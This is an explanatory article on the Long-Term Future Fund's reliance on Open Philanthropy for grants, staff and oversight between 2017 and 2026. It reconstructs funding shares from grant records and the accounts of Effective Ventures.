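# The Long-Term Future Fund's reliance on Open Philanthropy and its search for independent donors, 2017 to 2026

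## What the Long-Term Future Fund was and how it was tied to Open Philanthropy

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made small grants, mainly to individuals and new projects, and mainly for work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their money and time do the most good, and particularly its longtermist strand, which puts great weight on the lives of future generations. The fund opened in 2017, and its managers closed it in August 2026. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total.

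The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) got a large part of its money from Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder in the same field. The LTFF put that share at about 40% "historically" in a 2023 appeal to donors, while the payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *April 2023*, gave about 45% for 2022. Both figures are under half, so the claim that Open Philanthropy provided most of the LTFF's money needs testing. Open Philanthropy also paid the running costs of EA Funds and employed the LTFF's chair.

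### The organisations

Open Philanthropy employed the staff who investigated grants. Most of the money they directed belonged to Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. (Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.)

EA Funds was much smaller. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement, founded it, and it opened to donors on 28 February 2017, according to EA Funds' *Update on Effective Altruism Funds*. It was meant to let donors leave the choice of recipients to people who knew a field. Besides the LTFF, EA Funds ran funds for animal welfare and for global health and development, as well as the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which paid for effective altruism community projects and relied on Open Philanthropy more heavily than the LTFF did.

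None of these funds was a separate legal entity. For most of its life the LTFF was part of Effective Ventures, a charity that legally housed several projects, received their donations and paid out their grants. The names are confusing because Effective Ventures was itself called CEA until 2022. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) explains the history (calebp is the forum name of Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds). CEA ran EA Funds directly until 2020. The two were then separate projects under Effective Ventures until 2025, when EA Funds rejoined CEA as Effective Ventures wound down. EA Funds had two full-time employees at the time.

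### How an application was decided

Individuals, non-profits and academic institutions could all apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, according to EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*. An early call, *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday*, suggested asking for funding to spend a few months learning a new field, or a year testing an idea that might grow into an organisation. The fund later published fictional examples of typical grants to show donors what their money would support. One was $7,500 for a physics doctoral student to spend four months moving into AI safety, and another was $55,000 for a theoretical computer scientist to spend a year studying the failures of advanced models. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and approved 263, with an average grant of about $34,600.

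The fund managers, who chose which applications to fund, mostly had other jobs. They spent between 3 and 10 hours a week on the fund, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023). Asya Bergal chaired the fund from February 2021 until 2023. Each application went first to one manager, the "principal investigator", who assessed its likely benefits, possible harms and cost, and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average was above a threshold.

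That threshold was the LTFF's funding bar, which changed with how much money the fund had. It was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 after that. An application averaging 2.7 would have passed at any time up to that July and failed afterwards. Linch Zhang, a fund manager, and Parikh estimated in the same appeal to donors that $5 million over six months would pay for everything above 2.5, and $7.5 million for everything above 2.0. Scores far from the bar meant rather little, because managers wanted to know whether a project would clear it and spent no effort on separating good applications from superb ones.

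In practice, few people looked at each application. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session that Zhang (2023) opened, one manager said two or three people usually evaluated an application. Another said that a single manager assessed the vast majority and the chair then checked the result. Bergal, who did the checking, described the same default. She thought the culture had gone from "lively epistemic forum" to "solitary grantmaking machine". The chair was therefore involved in most grants, and from April 2021 the chair was also an Open Philanthropy employee.

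The fund relied on part-timers partly by choice. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the managers' farewell, gives the reasoning: people who spend most of their week doing research or running organisations stay in touch with the work they are judging, while full-time grantmakers tend to lose touch with it.

It also pushed the fund towards small grants. In the fund's December 2020 *Long Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything*, managers said that their light process worked for small projects but was not enough to hold an organisation with a budget of $1 million a year to account. They also lacked the money, since three organisations at $500,000 a year each would have used up almost the whole budget. One manager compared the role to venture funding, in which an early investor pays for the first attempt and others invest once there are results to judge. Another said that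 employers avoid promising but risky hires because firing people is painful, so a grant for some months of independent work lets such a person build a record first.

EA Funds observed that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs at all, and that many institutional funders do not make grants of that size. One LTFF manager guessed in 2023 that Open Philanthropy made about as many longtermist grants as the LTFF did, but that its grants were 10 to 20 times as large.

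### Two dollars on their way to a grantee

A dollar that an individual gave to the LTFF in 2022 was legally a gift to Effective Ventures, which had to keep it for LTFF grants. The money stayed in the fund's balance until the managers recommended a grant. Staff at Effective Ventures then carried out due diligence, the legal and financial checks on the recipient, and sent the money. Effective Ventures had some influence at this stage because it carried the legal risk. Grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to politics were harder to handle.

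Before Good Ventures money reached the LTFF, someone at Open Philanthropy had to decide that the fund deserved support. For example, Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2022) records a grant of $7,783,000 over two years to EA Funds via CEA, made in February 2022 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The money was for regranting by the LTFF and the EAIF, which means that those funds would choose the final recipients. The same managers handled this money and individual donations, and they applied the same threshold to both. Good Ventures listed a single sum for the two funds, so the entry alone does not show the LTFF's share.

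Some of Open Philanthropy's money paid for the staff and systems that handled applications, rather than for grants. These operations cost around $700,000 a year for all four funds. The LTFF could keep its promise to donors that 100% of their donations would go to grantees because someone else covered these costs. Open Philanthropy covered all of them in the year before August 2023.

### Money, staff and oversight

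As the two organisations began to separate, Parikh, writing as calebp (2023), described the links between them in *EA Funds organisational update*. There were three kinds of link, which are worth distinguishing because one could end while another continued. By 2025, for instance, Open Philanthropy still paid the running costs of EA Funds but no longer paid for its grants.

Parikh described Open Philanthropy's restrictions on its money as minimal, both for regranting and for operations. But one manager said in the 2023 question session that, as they understood it, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund an organisation both directly and through the LTFF. The managers therefore spent less time evaluating organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported, but did not do the same for individuals. The LTFF would have made fewer grants without Open Philanthropy's money for regranting, but if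 its operating costs had gone unpaid, it might have been unable to make any.

Shared staff were the second link. Bergal joined the LTFF in June 2020 and became chair in February 2021, so she was already chairing the fund when Open Philanthropy hired her that April. Max Daniel, the EAIF's chair, also joined Open Philanthropy, in November 2022. Nick Beckstead, who managed the LTFF at the start, already worked at Open Philanthropy when he took the role, and CEA's *EA Funds* quotes him saying that he was meant to make the grants he could not make there. Open Philanthropy employees worked for EA Funds as volunteers, so the LTFF did not pay for its chair's time. Bergal wrote that her time at the LTFF led her to press her Open Philanthropy team to make grants faster.

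Oversight ran mainly through Claire Zabel, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy who supervised both Bergal and Daniel there. She also sat on the board of Effective Ventures in Britain, the LTFF's legal host, and in that role met Parikh regularly to hear how EA Funds was doing and to advise him on strategy and daily business. The LTFF's description on Manifund, a website where projects raise money, also listed Open Philanthropy grantmakers among the fund's advisers. Nothing in Parikh's account suggests that Zabel approved or blocked individual grants, and he maintained that Open Philanthropy as an organisation saw little of what EA Funds did, even if Bergal and Daniel saw a lot. But because Zabel was senior to the LTFF's chair at Open Philanthropy and helped govern the fund's legal host, it would be hard to call the relationship arm's length.

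### What another donor's gift changed

The effect of a further gift from an independent donor depends on fungibility, the extent to which one donor's gift frees another donor's money for other uses. A donor cannot work out that effect just from knowing that Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the money.

Suppose, with invented figures, that independent donors give the LTFF $3 million in a year and Open Philanthropy gives $2 million, or 40% of the total. A new donor then adds $500,000. If Open Philanthropy wants the LTFF to have exactly $5 million, it cuts its own grant to $1.5 million. The LTFF still has $5 million, and the new donor has in effect paid for whatever Open Philanthropy does with the $500,000 it saved. If Open Philanthropy instead gives $2 million regardless of what others give, the LTFF has $5.5 million and can lower its bar for funding slightly. The same 40% starting share is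 therefore compatible with the new gift being completely fungible or not fungible at all.

It therefore matters how Open Philanthropy decided how much to give. The 2022 award, a stated amount over two years, looks more like a fixed grant, at least while it lasted. But whoever decided on the next award could take into account what other donors had given in the meantime, in which case the money would still be fungible, only with a delay.

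Money given to the LTFF can also be fungible with Open Philanthropy's when the LTFF pays for an individual project that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded. In the 2023 question session, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had seen both sets of applications estimated that about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. That suggests the effect is fairly small, though some of the other 90% might have applied to Open Philanthropy if the LTFF hadn't existed.

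### A second funder, seen by an applicant

When a field has only one funder, a refusal can end a project, whatever the reason for it. Often the reason had little to do with merit. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy had one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants and no open call for proposals in that area. That grantmaker warned against treating a lack of Open Philanthropy funding as a judgment of a project's value. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, which argues for supporting the fund, says that other funders took applications only at certain times or expected a long track record, and that many avoided anything controversial.

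A second funder helps with most of this even if its managers agree with Open Philanthropy about everything, because they only need the time to read the application and the willingness to make a small or awkward grant. But if Open Philanthropy's staff have read a proposal and think it is weak, a fund whose managers share their views or defer to them will also reject it. A second funder helps that applicant only if someone there disagrees with Open Philanthropy and feels free to act on it.

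Such disagreement has a drawback, because a project that every funder should refuse may still find one that accepts it. Zhang had collected examples of this kind of adverse selection, in which projects still looking for money are disproportionately those that other funders had good reason to decline. Most of the examples came from Zhang's own work at the LTFF, and in many of them another grantmaker or a private donor later funded the project.

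## 2017 to 2021: the fund's first managers and donors

Nick Beckstead was the Long-Term Future Fund's only manager when it opened. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) names one manager for each of four funds. Beckstead managed both this fund, first called the long-run future fund, and one for building the effective altruism movement. He was a programme officer at Open Philanthropy and a trustee of CEA. The other two managers came from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works closely with it.

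Beckstead had previously run a similar pool of money, the EA Giving Group, which was an early backer of several new organisations working on catastrophic risks. The group asked for contributions of at least $5,000, while the new fund had no minimum.

### The small donor's puzzle

It was unclear what a $500 donation to the fund would change, because Beckstead already recommended grants from a far larger pool of money and could usually recommend projects he liked there. A forum commenter called Larks asked CEA, "Under what circumstances will the money end up going somewhere different?"

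Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, quoted Larks and gave CEA's answers. Open Philanthropy limited the share of any organisation's budget that it would fund, and Beckstead could use donors' money to cover the rest. Some projects were too small or too urgent to send to Cari Tuna and Open Philanthropy's leader, Holden Karnofsky, for approval. Others might have embarrassed Open Philanthropy, and a fund with a separate name could support them. The managers would also treat donations as additional to Open Philanthropy's spending on a cause, so a donor who cared mostly about the long-term future could increase total spending on it.

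Vaughan also addressed the worst case, in which Beckstead found nothing unusual to fund and gave the money to organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported. If Open Philanthropy cut its own support to match, the donation would in effect pay for the least valuable grant that Open Philanthropy expected to make, its "last dollar". Vaughan argued that this might still be better than the donor's alternatives, and quoted an Open Philanthropy estimate, which came with heavy caveats, that the last dollar would do more good than a gift to GiveWell's top charities.

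This argument is reasonable for a donor who trusts Open Philanthropy and wants to save time, but not for one who wants a second opinion, because in the worst case the donation would only add to the money spent according to Open Philanthropy's judgment. Vaughan conceded that giving Open Philanthropy staff control of more money could narrow the range of views behind it. If the three-month trial went well, CEA would aim for no more than half of the managers to be Open Philanthropy programme officers, although those officers might still control more than half of the money.

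CEA still had a practical reason to start with them. Nobody knew how much donors would give, and a specialist might have wasted a lot of time on a tiny fund. Open Philanthropy's officers already studied these fields, so they could grant a small sum sensibly with little extra work. Early donations were small. EA Funds reported in spring 2017 that the LTFF had received $118,342, plus $8,151 a month in recurring gifts. The four funds together had received $672,925 from about 403 donors, but $250,000 came from one new donor.

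### Beckstead's grants and the complaints of 2018

Beckstead made one grant from the LTFF in its first year, giving about $14,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps university researchers working on catastrophic risks. By one count in early 2018, about 95% of the money donors had given was still unspent. An influx of cryptocurrency donations followed, and the balance passed $1 million that spring.

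Donors complained about the delay and about where the money seemed to be going. According to the fund's page, its manager had a record of backing newer organisations and was likely to continue. But in April 2018 Beckstead wrote that he rarely gave much thought to unsolicited proposals for small new projects, because he lacked the time to vet them properly and thought badly vetted projects could do harm. He expected to make grants about once a year, largely to organisations he knew and had supported before. He referred small projects to EA Grants, another CEA programme, which was not taking applications when critics checked in July. One critic asked donors to stop giving to both of Beckstead's funds until CEA found more managers or published a plan.

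Beckstead wrote in a public reply that a major reason he had made so few grants was that he could make most of the ones he wanted through Open Philanthropy. He said he had concentrated on that work because it involved more money. His work at Open Philanthropy had made him a safe choice to manage the fund when it was small, but it gave him little reason to attend to the fund once it had grown. He regretted the wording about newer organisations and said he had never meant to promise a focus on them. He also agreed that a manager with more time would be preferable, if CEA could find a qualified one.

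Beckstead paid out the balance in August 2018. The Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2018* (2018) gives the amount as $917,000, while a critic put the total for his two funds at more than $1 million. Five organisations shared the money from the two funds: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does research on AI safety; the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning; the careers charity 80,000 Hours; Founders Pledge, which persuades entrepreneurs to give; and CEA itself. Beckstead set the amounts roughly by number of staff, with extra for MIRI, and encouraged the recipients to try spending money to save staff time.

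Donors could easily have picked all five organisations themselves. One anonymous critic wondered whether the explanation, a paragraph and four bullet points, was a joke or an insult. Another commenter thought that Beckstead's grants were no better than those he made at Open Philanthropy, or even noticeably different, so giving to the fund was much like giving to Open Philanthropy. But a former CEA employee who gave to both funds wrote that Beckstead's full-time job, and the colleagues he could test his views on, were the reasons to trust him with the money.

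### Outside managers, 2018 to 2020

CEA replaced Beckstead in autumn 2018 with a committee chaired by Matt Fallshaw, an entrepreneur. The other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. CEA hoped a team would put in more hours, know more people and explain its grants more fully, and it scheduled three rounds a year. Fallshaw left in mid-2019 and Wage became chair, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019). Beckstead stayed on as an adviser until at least 2021.

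The new chair, Fallshaw, had different ties. He had only recently left MIRI's board and still spent almost half his time on MIRI projects. MIRI was also one of the recipients in the team's first round of grants, which totalled about $95,500 according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018). The rest went to Ought, another established AI research organisation, and to newer projects such as a summer school on AI and an online forecasting community. The field was so small that someone who knew enough to judge the applications and didn't work for the main funder was quite likely to be close to one of the grantees.

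But the committee did fund the small projects that Beckstead had turned away. In 2019 it invited applications from individuals and small teams who needed less than about $100,000, which it thought was less than other grantmakers were likely to give. Small donors could now fund work that Open Philanthropy mostly did not, even if the fund's managers agreed with Open Philanthropy's staff about what mattered.

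The fund stayed small under Wage. It gave an average of about $450,000 a round in 2019 and 2020, or $1.35 million a year. In 2020 it funded 34 of 211 applications, about one in six, with an average grant of roughly $38,000. The managers were volunteers, as they said in the December 2020 question session, *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020).

The fund's accounts of these years name no large institutional donor, and most of its money seems to have come from individuals. In April 2021 a forum user asked why Open Philanthropy did not start giving the LTFF $1 million a year. Bergal answered that the fund would probably approach larger institutions if it remained short of money. The LTFF was therefore most independent of Open Philanthropy, in both money and management, when it was giving away less than a sixth of what it would give in the year to March 2023.

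### An Open Philanthropy employee in the chair again

Bergal succeeded Wage in February 2021. EA Funds announced the new team the following month in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas_ and SamDeere, 2021). Jonas Vollmer headed EA Funds, and Sam Deere worked with him. EA Funds had run the selection privately, asking its managers, trustees and advisers to suggest people. It received 66 applications from new candidates across three funds and gave them work tests, which reviewers mostly marked without knowing who had written them. A committee of Vollmer, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Claire Zabel and Beckstead then made the decisions. Zabel and Beckstead sat on it as CEA trustees, but both also worked at Open Philanthropy.

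Bergal was a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, and had already spent an autumn at Open Philanthropy as an analyst. EA Funds disclosed in the announcement that she had "recently accepted a role at Open Philanthropy", where she started in April. It said it had considered the implications and expected the benefits to outweigh the downsides, but it did not specify either. Her appointment fit poorly with one reason the same post gave for appointing new managers. EA Funds wanted to give good grantmakers money to distribute if they did not already control any, and it gave a programme officer at a large foundation as an example of someone who already did.

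The fund had some safeguards. Bergal said that EA Funds had deliberately chosen managers with different views, and that strong enthusiasm from one manager counted for a lot, so the fund had made many grants that some of its managers would have rejected. She also put a disclaimer above her own grants in the payout reports. In the report *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, she wrote that applicants should not take a grant from the LTFF as a sign that Open Philanthropy was more likely to fund them, or a refusal as a sign that it was less likely. The draft conflict-of-interest policy that Vollmer posted in January 2022 was less helpful because it covered managers who were close to an applicant, such as friends and housemates, but had no rule for a manager who worked for another funder.

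### Rolling applications and the need for more money

The fund was already short of money when Bergal took over. In *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (abergal, 2021; abergal is her forum handle), she reported 129 applications in the March round. She expected to spend between $1.5 million and $2 million on that round, three to four times as much as in any of the previous five, which would use up most of the balance. The average request had also risen, from about $50,000 in April 2019 to about $80,000. She had previously guessed that the fund could spend $2 million in 2021 without lowering its bar, but she now thought $4 million to $8 million was plausible.

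In June 2021 the fund began assessing applications as they arrived. Since 2019 it had technically accepted them at any time, but it had answered them in batches three or four months apart. *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* (Jonas_, 2021) set a target of 21 days for most decisions and 42 days for all of them. Bergal credited the idea for the new system to Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager, and later called it the biggest change she had pushed for. She thought it brought in good projects that other funders never saw. One reader of the announcement knew of people who had moved on to less valuable work because no round was open when they needed a grant.

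A fund with rolling applications needs money all year, while one that works in rounds can spend what it has and then wait. If money runs short, a fund with rolling applications has to turn down in November what it would have funded in June. Between August and December 2021, the LTFF paid out $2.08 million to 34 grantees, as many grantees as in the whole of 2020. Its three payout reports covering November 2020 to the end of 2021 add up to $4.7 million. Rolling applications can explain only part of this growth, because the March round came before them, and Vollmer thought that more advertising by EA Funds had plausibly helped bring in that round's applicants.

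In 2021 the managers also stopped requiring grantees to agree to a public report, and their write-ups became shorter. Bergal defended the changes because they left more time for making grants and attracted applicants who wanted privacy. But small donors had less information to judge whether the fund's choices differed from Open Philanthropy's.

### Where the money came from in 2021

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied part of what the fund needed through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises wealthy donors on grants. Six recommenders each estimate how much good further money would do at each applicant organisation, the donors indicate how far they want to rely on each recommender, and software combines the answers into suggested grants. Tallinn's share for the LTFF was $675,000 in the first half of 2021, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1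 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). In the second half it was $1,417,000, the largest sum in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021).

Tallinn's money was independent of Open Philanthropy, but Habryka, an LTFF manager, was a recommender in both rounds. He was one of six, but the procedure favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about.

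The LTFF and the SFF also shared costs. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) explains that when the LTFF gave $200,000 to David Krueger's new AI safety group at Cambridge, it arranged to get back the first $120,000 of any SFF grant to him. Tallinn's grants for that half-year included $1 million for the group. The two funders had agreed in advance whose money would replace whose. Donors to the LTFF could rarely find this out when the other funder was Open Philanthropy.

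Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $2,583,000 at the end of 2021. *Long-Term Future Fund*, a report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists this grant next to Tallinn's $1,417,000, and the two total exactly $4 million. This could be a coincidence, or Open Philanthropy may have decided that the fund should have $4 million from large donors and given whatever Tallinn did not. In that case, each dollar from Tallinn would have reduced Open Philanthropy's grant by a dollar.

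Smaller donors were still giving in 2021. A forum commenter estimated from the fund's public figures that it had raised about $3.6 million that year by the end of November. That total may include some of the large gifts, so the small donors' share is uncertain. Bergal did not expect small donors to keep up with the applications, and guessed in the same payout report that the fund would rely mainly on larger funders from then on.

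## 2022 to mid-2023: how much of the money came from Open Philanthropy

In 2022, Open Philanthropy supplied somewhat less than half of the LTFF's money and most of the EAIF's. In a joint appeal for the two funds, Linch Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), put the shares at 40% for the LTFF and 84% for the EAIF. Bergal and colleagues put the LTFF's share at 45%. Neither Zhang nor Bergal and colleagues explained the calculation, so readers who want the dollar amount have to work it out from spending totals and grant records.

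The Long-Term Future Fund said that Open Philanthropy had historically provided about 40% of its money. That figure can only describe the recent past, since the fund's managers named no large institutional donor in 2019 or 2020.

### What the LTFF spent in 2022

The managers gave two different totals for 2022. Zhang opened the September 2023 question session by saying the fund had made about 250 grants worth about $10 million, and Parikh also put the total at $10 million in the comments on his organisational update. But in the joint appeal, Zhang put the LTFF's payouts at $12 million.

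The $12 million probably covers more than a year. Bergal and colleagues reported payments of $12.16 million, in 327 grants, for the 16 months from January 2022 to April 2023. If the LTFF had paid out $12 million by the end of 2022, that would leave only about $160,000 for the next four months, yet they put its spending at about $1 million a month from March to May 2023. The joint appeal gave the total payouts for the four funds as about $35 million. Its figures for the individual funds add up to $36.2 million, or $34.2 million if the LTFF paid out $10 million, so they also fit better with the lower LTFF figure.

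Even $10 million was more than seven times the roughly $1.3 million the fund gave away in 2020. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal put the 263 grants made between March 2022 and March 2023 at about $9.1 million. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. The fund was also accepting about 30% of applications, up from one in six in 2020.

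The fund's larger grants included $316,000 in June 2022 to SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with established mentors, and $200,000 to three developers building Manifold Markets, a forecasting site where users bet play money. Bergal and colleagues calculated that 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022 would have failed the higher bar that the fund adopted in November. With a smaller budget, the managers would have cut roughly these grants first.

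The managers' time did not grow with the budget. The median applicant waited 29 days for an answer between January 2022 and April 2023, so the fund missed its 2021 target of deciding most applications within 21 days. Bergal thought part-time managers with other jobs were poorly suited to handling so many separate deadlines, and she accepted a fair share of the blame.

### A first estimate

If the LTFF's income in 2022 matched its spending of $10 million to $12 million, Open Philanthropy's 40% share came to between $4 million and $4.8 million. A 45% share would have been $4.5 million to $5.4 million.

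But income and spending may well have differed, because a fund can spend money it received the year before. Effective Ventures (2023) reported the income and spending of its British charity's grantmaking through EA Funds. In the year to June 2022, this part of the charity took in £17.1 million and spent £14.7 million. The next year it took in £12.3 million and spent £17.5 million, and its balance fell by more than half, to about £5 million. These figures combine all four funds and leave out the charity's US sister organization, so they don't give the LTFF's own balance. But they make it risky to assume that the LTFF spent no more than it received in 2022. If it drew on savings that year, 40% of its income was less than $4 million.

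### The grants on record

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both published short descriptions of the grants. Five awards to EA Funds before August 2023 bear on the question.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose | Available for LTFF grants |
|---|---:|---|---|
| February 2022 | $7,783,000 | Regranting by the LTFF and the EAIF over two years | Part; split unpublished |
| August 2022 | $573,000 | Operating expenses | None |
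| September 2022 | $4,929,000 | Regranting by the EAIF | None |
| February 2023 | $3,150,000 | $150,000 for operating expenses; the rest for regranting by both funds | Part of $3,000,000 |
| May 2023 | $3,370,000 | Operating expenses and regranting by both funds | Part; split unpublished |

Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* (2022) gives the date of the largest award and describes it as two grants. The operating award, which Good Ventures listed under August 2022, paid for no regranting. A separate Good Ventures description explains that it was mainly for the salaries of staff working on technology and grant logistics. Open Philanthropy reserved the $4,929,000 for the EAIF. Good Ventures separated the operating money from the rest of the February 2023 award, but its *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (May 2023)* (2023) gives no such breakdown.

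The five awards total $19.8 million. About $4.9 million of that was for the EAIF alone, and at least $723,000 was for operating expenses. The remaining $14.2 million went to the two funds jointly, minus whatever part of the May award paid for operations. None of the five was for the LTFF alone. (The next award, which Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* (2023) puts at $5,026,513, came after Open Philanthropy had replaced its fixed grants with the donation match.)

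There may be a sixth award. Open Philanthropy (2025) referred to its "November 2022 support" when describing a later grant for operating expenses, but the published lists contain no award to EA Funds with that date. Open Philanthropy may have meant the August 2022 award, since it described the purpose of that operating grant and the later one in almost the same words. A separate award for operations would not change the amount the LTFF had available for regranting.

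### Fitting the shares to the grants

Open Philanthropy's recorded awards are too small for the published percentages to be shares of the funds' spending. If they were, Open Philanthropy would have provided $4 million of the LTFF's $10 million and 84% of the EAIF's $13 million, or $10.9 million, for a total of $14.9 million. But it awarded the two funds only $12.7 million for regranting in 2022, even counting all of the two-year award in that year. The gap is about $2.2 million, or $3 million if the LTFF spent $12 million.

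The $2,583,000 grant that the LTFF reported at the end of 2021 may explain part of this. The $7,783,000 awarded in February 2022 consisted of two grants, and subtracting the LTFF's grant from it leaves exactly $5,200,000. Such a round remainder suggests that one of the two was the LTFF's grant and the other was $5.2 million for the EAIF.

This is only an inference from the arithmetic, but it fits the EAIF's figures well. Adding the September award to $5.2 million gives $10.1 million, which is 84% of about $12.1 million, fairly close to the $13 million the EAIF paid out.

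It works less well for the LTFF. If $2,583,000 was 40% of its income, the LTFF took in about $6.5 million in 2022 and needed another $3.5 million from savings to spend $10 million. That seems like a lot for a fund that had been short of money in early 2021. One outside count of funding for the effective altruism movement put Open Philanthropy's contribution at $2.9 million, or 39% of the LTFF's income, which implies an income of about $7.4 million. That count focused on movement building, so it may have left out some of the LTFF's money.

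Open Philanthropy therefore probably contributed between $2.6 million and $4.8 million to the LTFF's grants in 2022. The lower end fits the grant records better, but the upper end would have required less money from savings.

Judging by these records, the claim that Open Philanthropy provided most of the LTFF's money is probably false for 2022, although it would have been true of the EAIF. To cover more than half of the $10 million that the LTFF spent, Open Philanthropy would have had to give it more than $5 million of the February award. That would have left the EAIF with less than $2.8 million from the award and less than $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy for the whole year. This is at most about 59% of what the EAIF paid out, compared with the 84% that its managers reported.

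### Running costs

The 40% seems to exclude running costs, for which EA Funds raised money separately. According to calebp, Open Philanthropy covered all of these costs in the year to August 2023, and the grant records roughly support this. Open Philanthropy gave $573,000 in August 2022 and $150,000 the following February, a total of $723,000, while annual costs were about $700,000. The May award added an unknown amount.

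Linch Zhang said that between 60% and 80% of this money paid the operations team at Effective Ventures for sending out grants, legal work, technology and other support. The rest went to contractors, to Parikh's salary of about $100,000 plus benefits, and to fund managers who took $60 an hour instead of volunteering. Most of the expense came from the LTFF and the EAIF, because the other two funds were much simpler to run. Zhang suggested that in future, LTFF donors and EAIF donors should each cover half of an expected $800,000 a year.

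If the $700,000 was split evenly too, the LTFF's part was about $350,000. Including it would raise Open Philanthropy's share from 40% to about 42%, assuming the LTFF's other income was $6 million. That increase would be too small to explain why Bergal and colleagues arrived at 45%.

### Why outsiders could not check the share

EA Funds' public dashboard of donations left out Open Philanthropy's grants. In the comments on his update, Parikh explained that the funds gave away much more than the dashboard showed because they also received money from institutions. The dashboard covered individual gifts made through Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to pledge part of their income and that took over the donation platform from EA Funds in 2021–22. It also missed gifts from some of the biggest individual donors, who gave by other routes.

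This confused people trying to track the funding. In one forum discussion, a writer reported steady growth at EA Funds, and a reader objected that the dashboard showed donations falling. Both had a point, since grants had grown while individual donations had dropped. The dashboard showed the LTFF's independent support shrinking, but not that a large funder was making up the difference.

The list of grants was also incomplete. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees asked the LTFF not to publish reports on their grants, which were worth $1.41 million, or 11% of the total the managers recommended. Adding up the public grants would therefore understate the total and overstate Open Philanthropy's share.

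Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) lists the LTFF separately in its figures for the year to June 2021, with an opening balance of £261,046. During that year, the charity merged this balance with those of the other funds into a single line for all grantmaking by EA Funds. The audited accounts from then on cannot be used to work out how much the LTFF received from any donor.

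Timing also affects the calculation of Open Philanthropy's share. A charity may count a grant as income when the donor commits to it, well before the money arrives. Effective Ventures was still waiting for £7.7 million from Open Philanthropy at the end of June 2023. If a grant was promised in 2022 and paid in 2023, two people could count it in different years and get different shares from the same records.

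The British charity that hosted the LTFF and was legally responsible for it relied on Open Philanthropy more heavily than the LTFF itself did. According to its accounts, the charity received £39.0 million from Open Philanthropy in the year to June 2023, about 63% of its income, and £38.3 million the year before, about 69%. This money paid for many projects besides EA Funds, so these percentages don't directly measure Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's grants.

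Effective Ventures also became more open about that relationship. In its 2022 accounts, it thanked Open Philanthropy as a main source of income but did not list the grants as transactions with related parties, meaning people or organisations with close ties to the charity. In its 2023 accounts, it listed the grants for both years as related-party transactions and disclosed that its trustee Claire Zabel had significant influence over some of Open Philanthropy's decisions about funding Effective Ventures' projects.

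### Heavier dependence at the EAIF

The EAIF depended on Open Philanthropy far more than the LTFF did. Open Philanthropy supplied 84% of the EAIF's income in 2022, and the fund's other donors together gave only about $2 million. The LTFF's other donors gave between $4 million and $6 million, depending on its total income that year, so without Open Philanthropy it could still have given away more than it did in 2020.

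Besides the $4,929,000 in September 2022, Open Philanthropy recorded an earlier grant of $500,000 for the EAIF alone. By one outside count, the EAIF also received about $2.4 million in direct donations between 2017 and 2021, roughly $1.9 million of it from Jaan Tallinn, the couple Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, and one anonymous donor.

Open Philanthropy's judgment also affected how much the EAIF's managers thought the fund should spend. In the joint appeal, Linch set a target of $800,000 a month, based on the part of the fund's past spending that the managers believed would meet Open Philanthropy's bar for community projects. Open Philanthropy had given only brief input and had not confirmed the estimate. The LTFF's target of $1 million a month was less directly tied to Open Philanthropy, but it was based on what Bergal, an Open Philanthropy employee, thought the wider field needed.

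### The first half of 2023

The LTFF's managers did not publish Open Philanthropy's share of the fund's money for early 2023, but it was probably higher than in 2022. Open Philanthropy awarded the two funds up to $6.37 million for regranting between February and May. Meanwhile, according to calebp, public donations to the LTFF had fallen to about $120,000 a month after technology shares and cryptocurrencies lost value and FTX collapsed. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose foundation had been a major funder of the same causes.

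At that rate, the public would give the LTFF $720,000 in six months. Even if the LTFF received only a third of Open Philanthropy's two awards, it would have received about $2.1 million, or about three times as much. Gifts from other institutions would reduce Open Philanthropy's share, but only large ones would bring it back to 40%.

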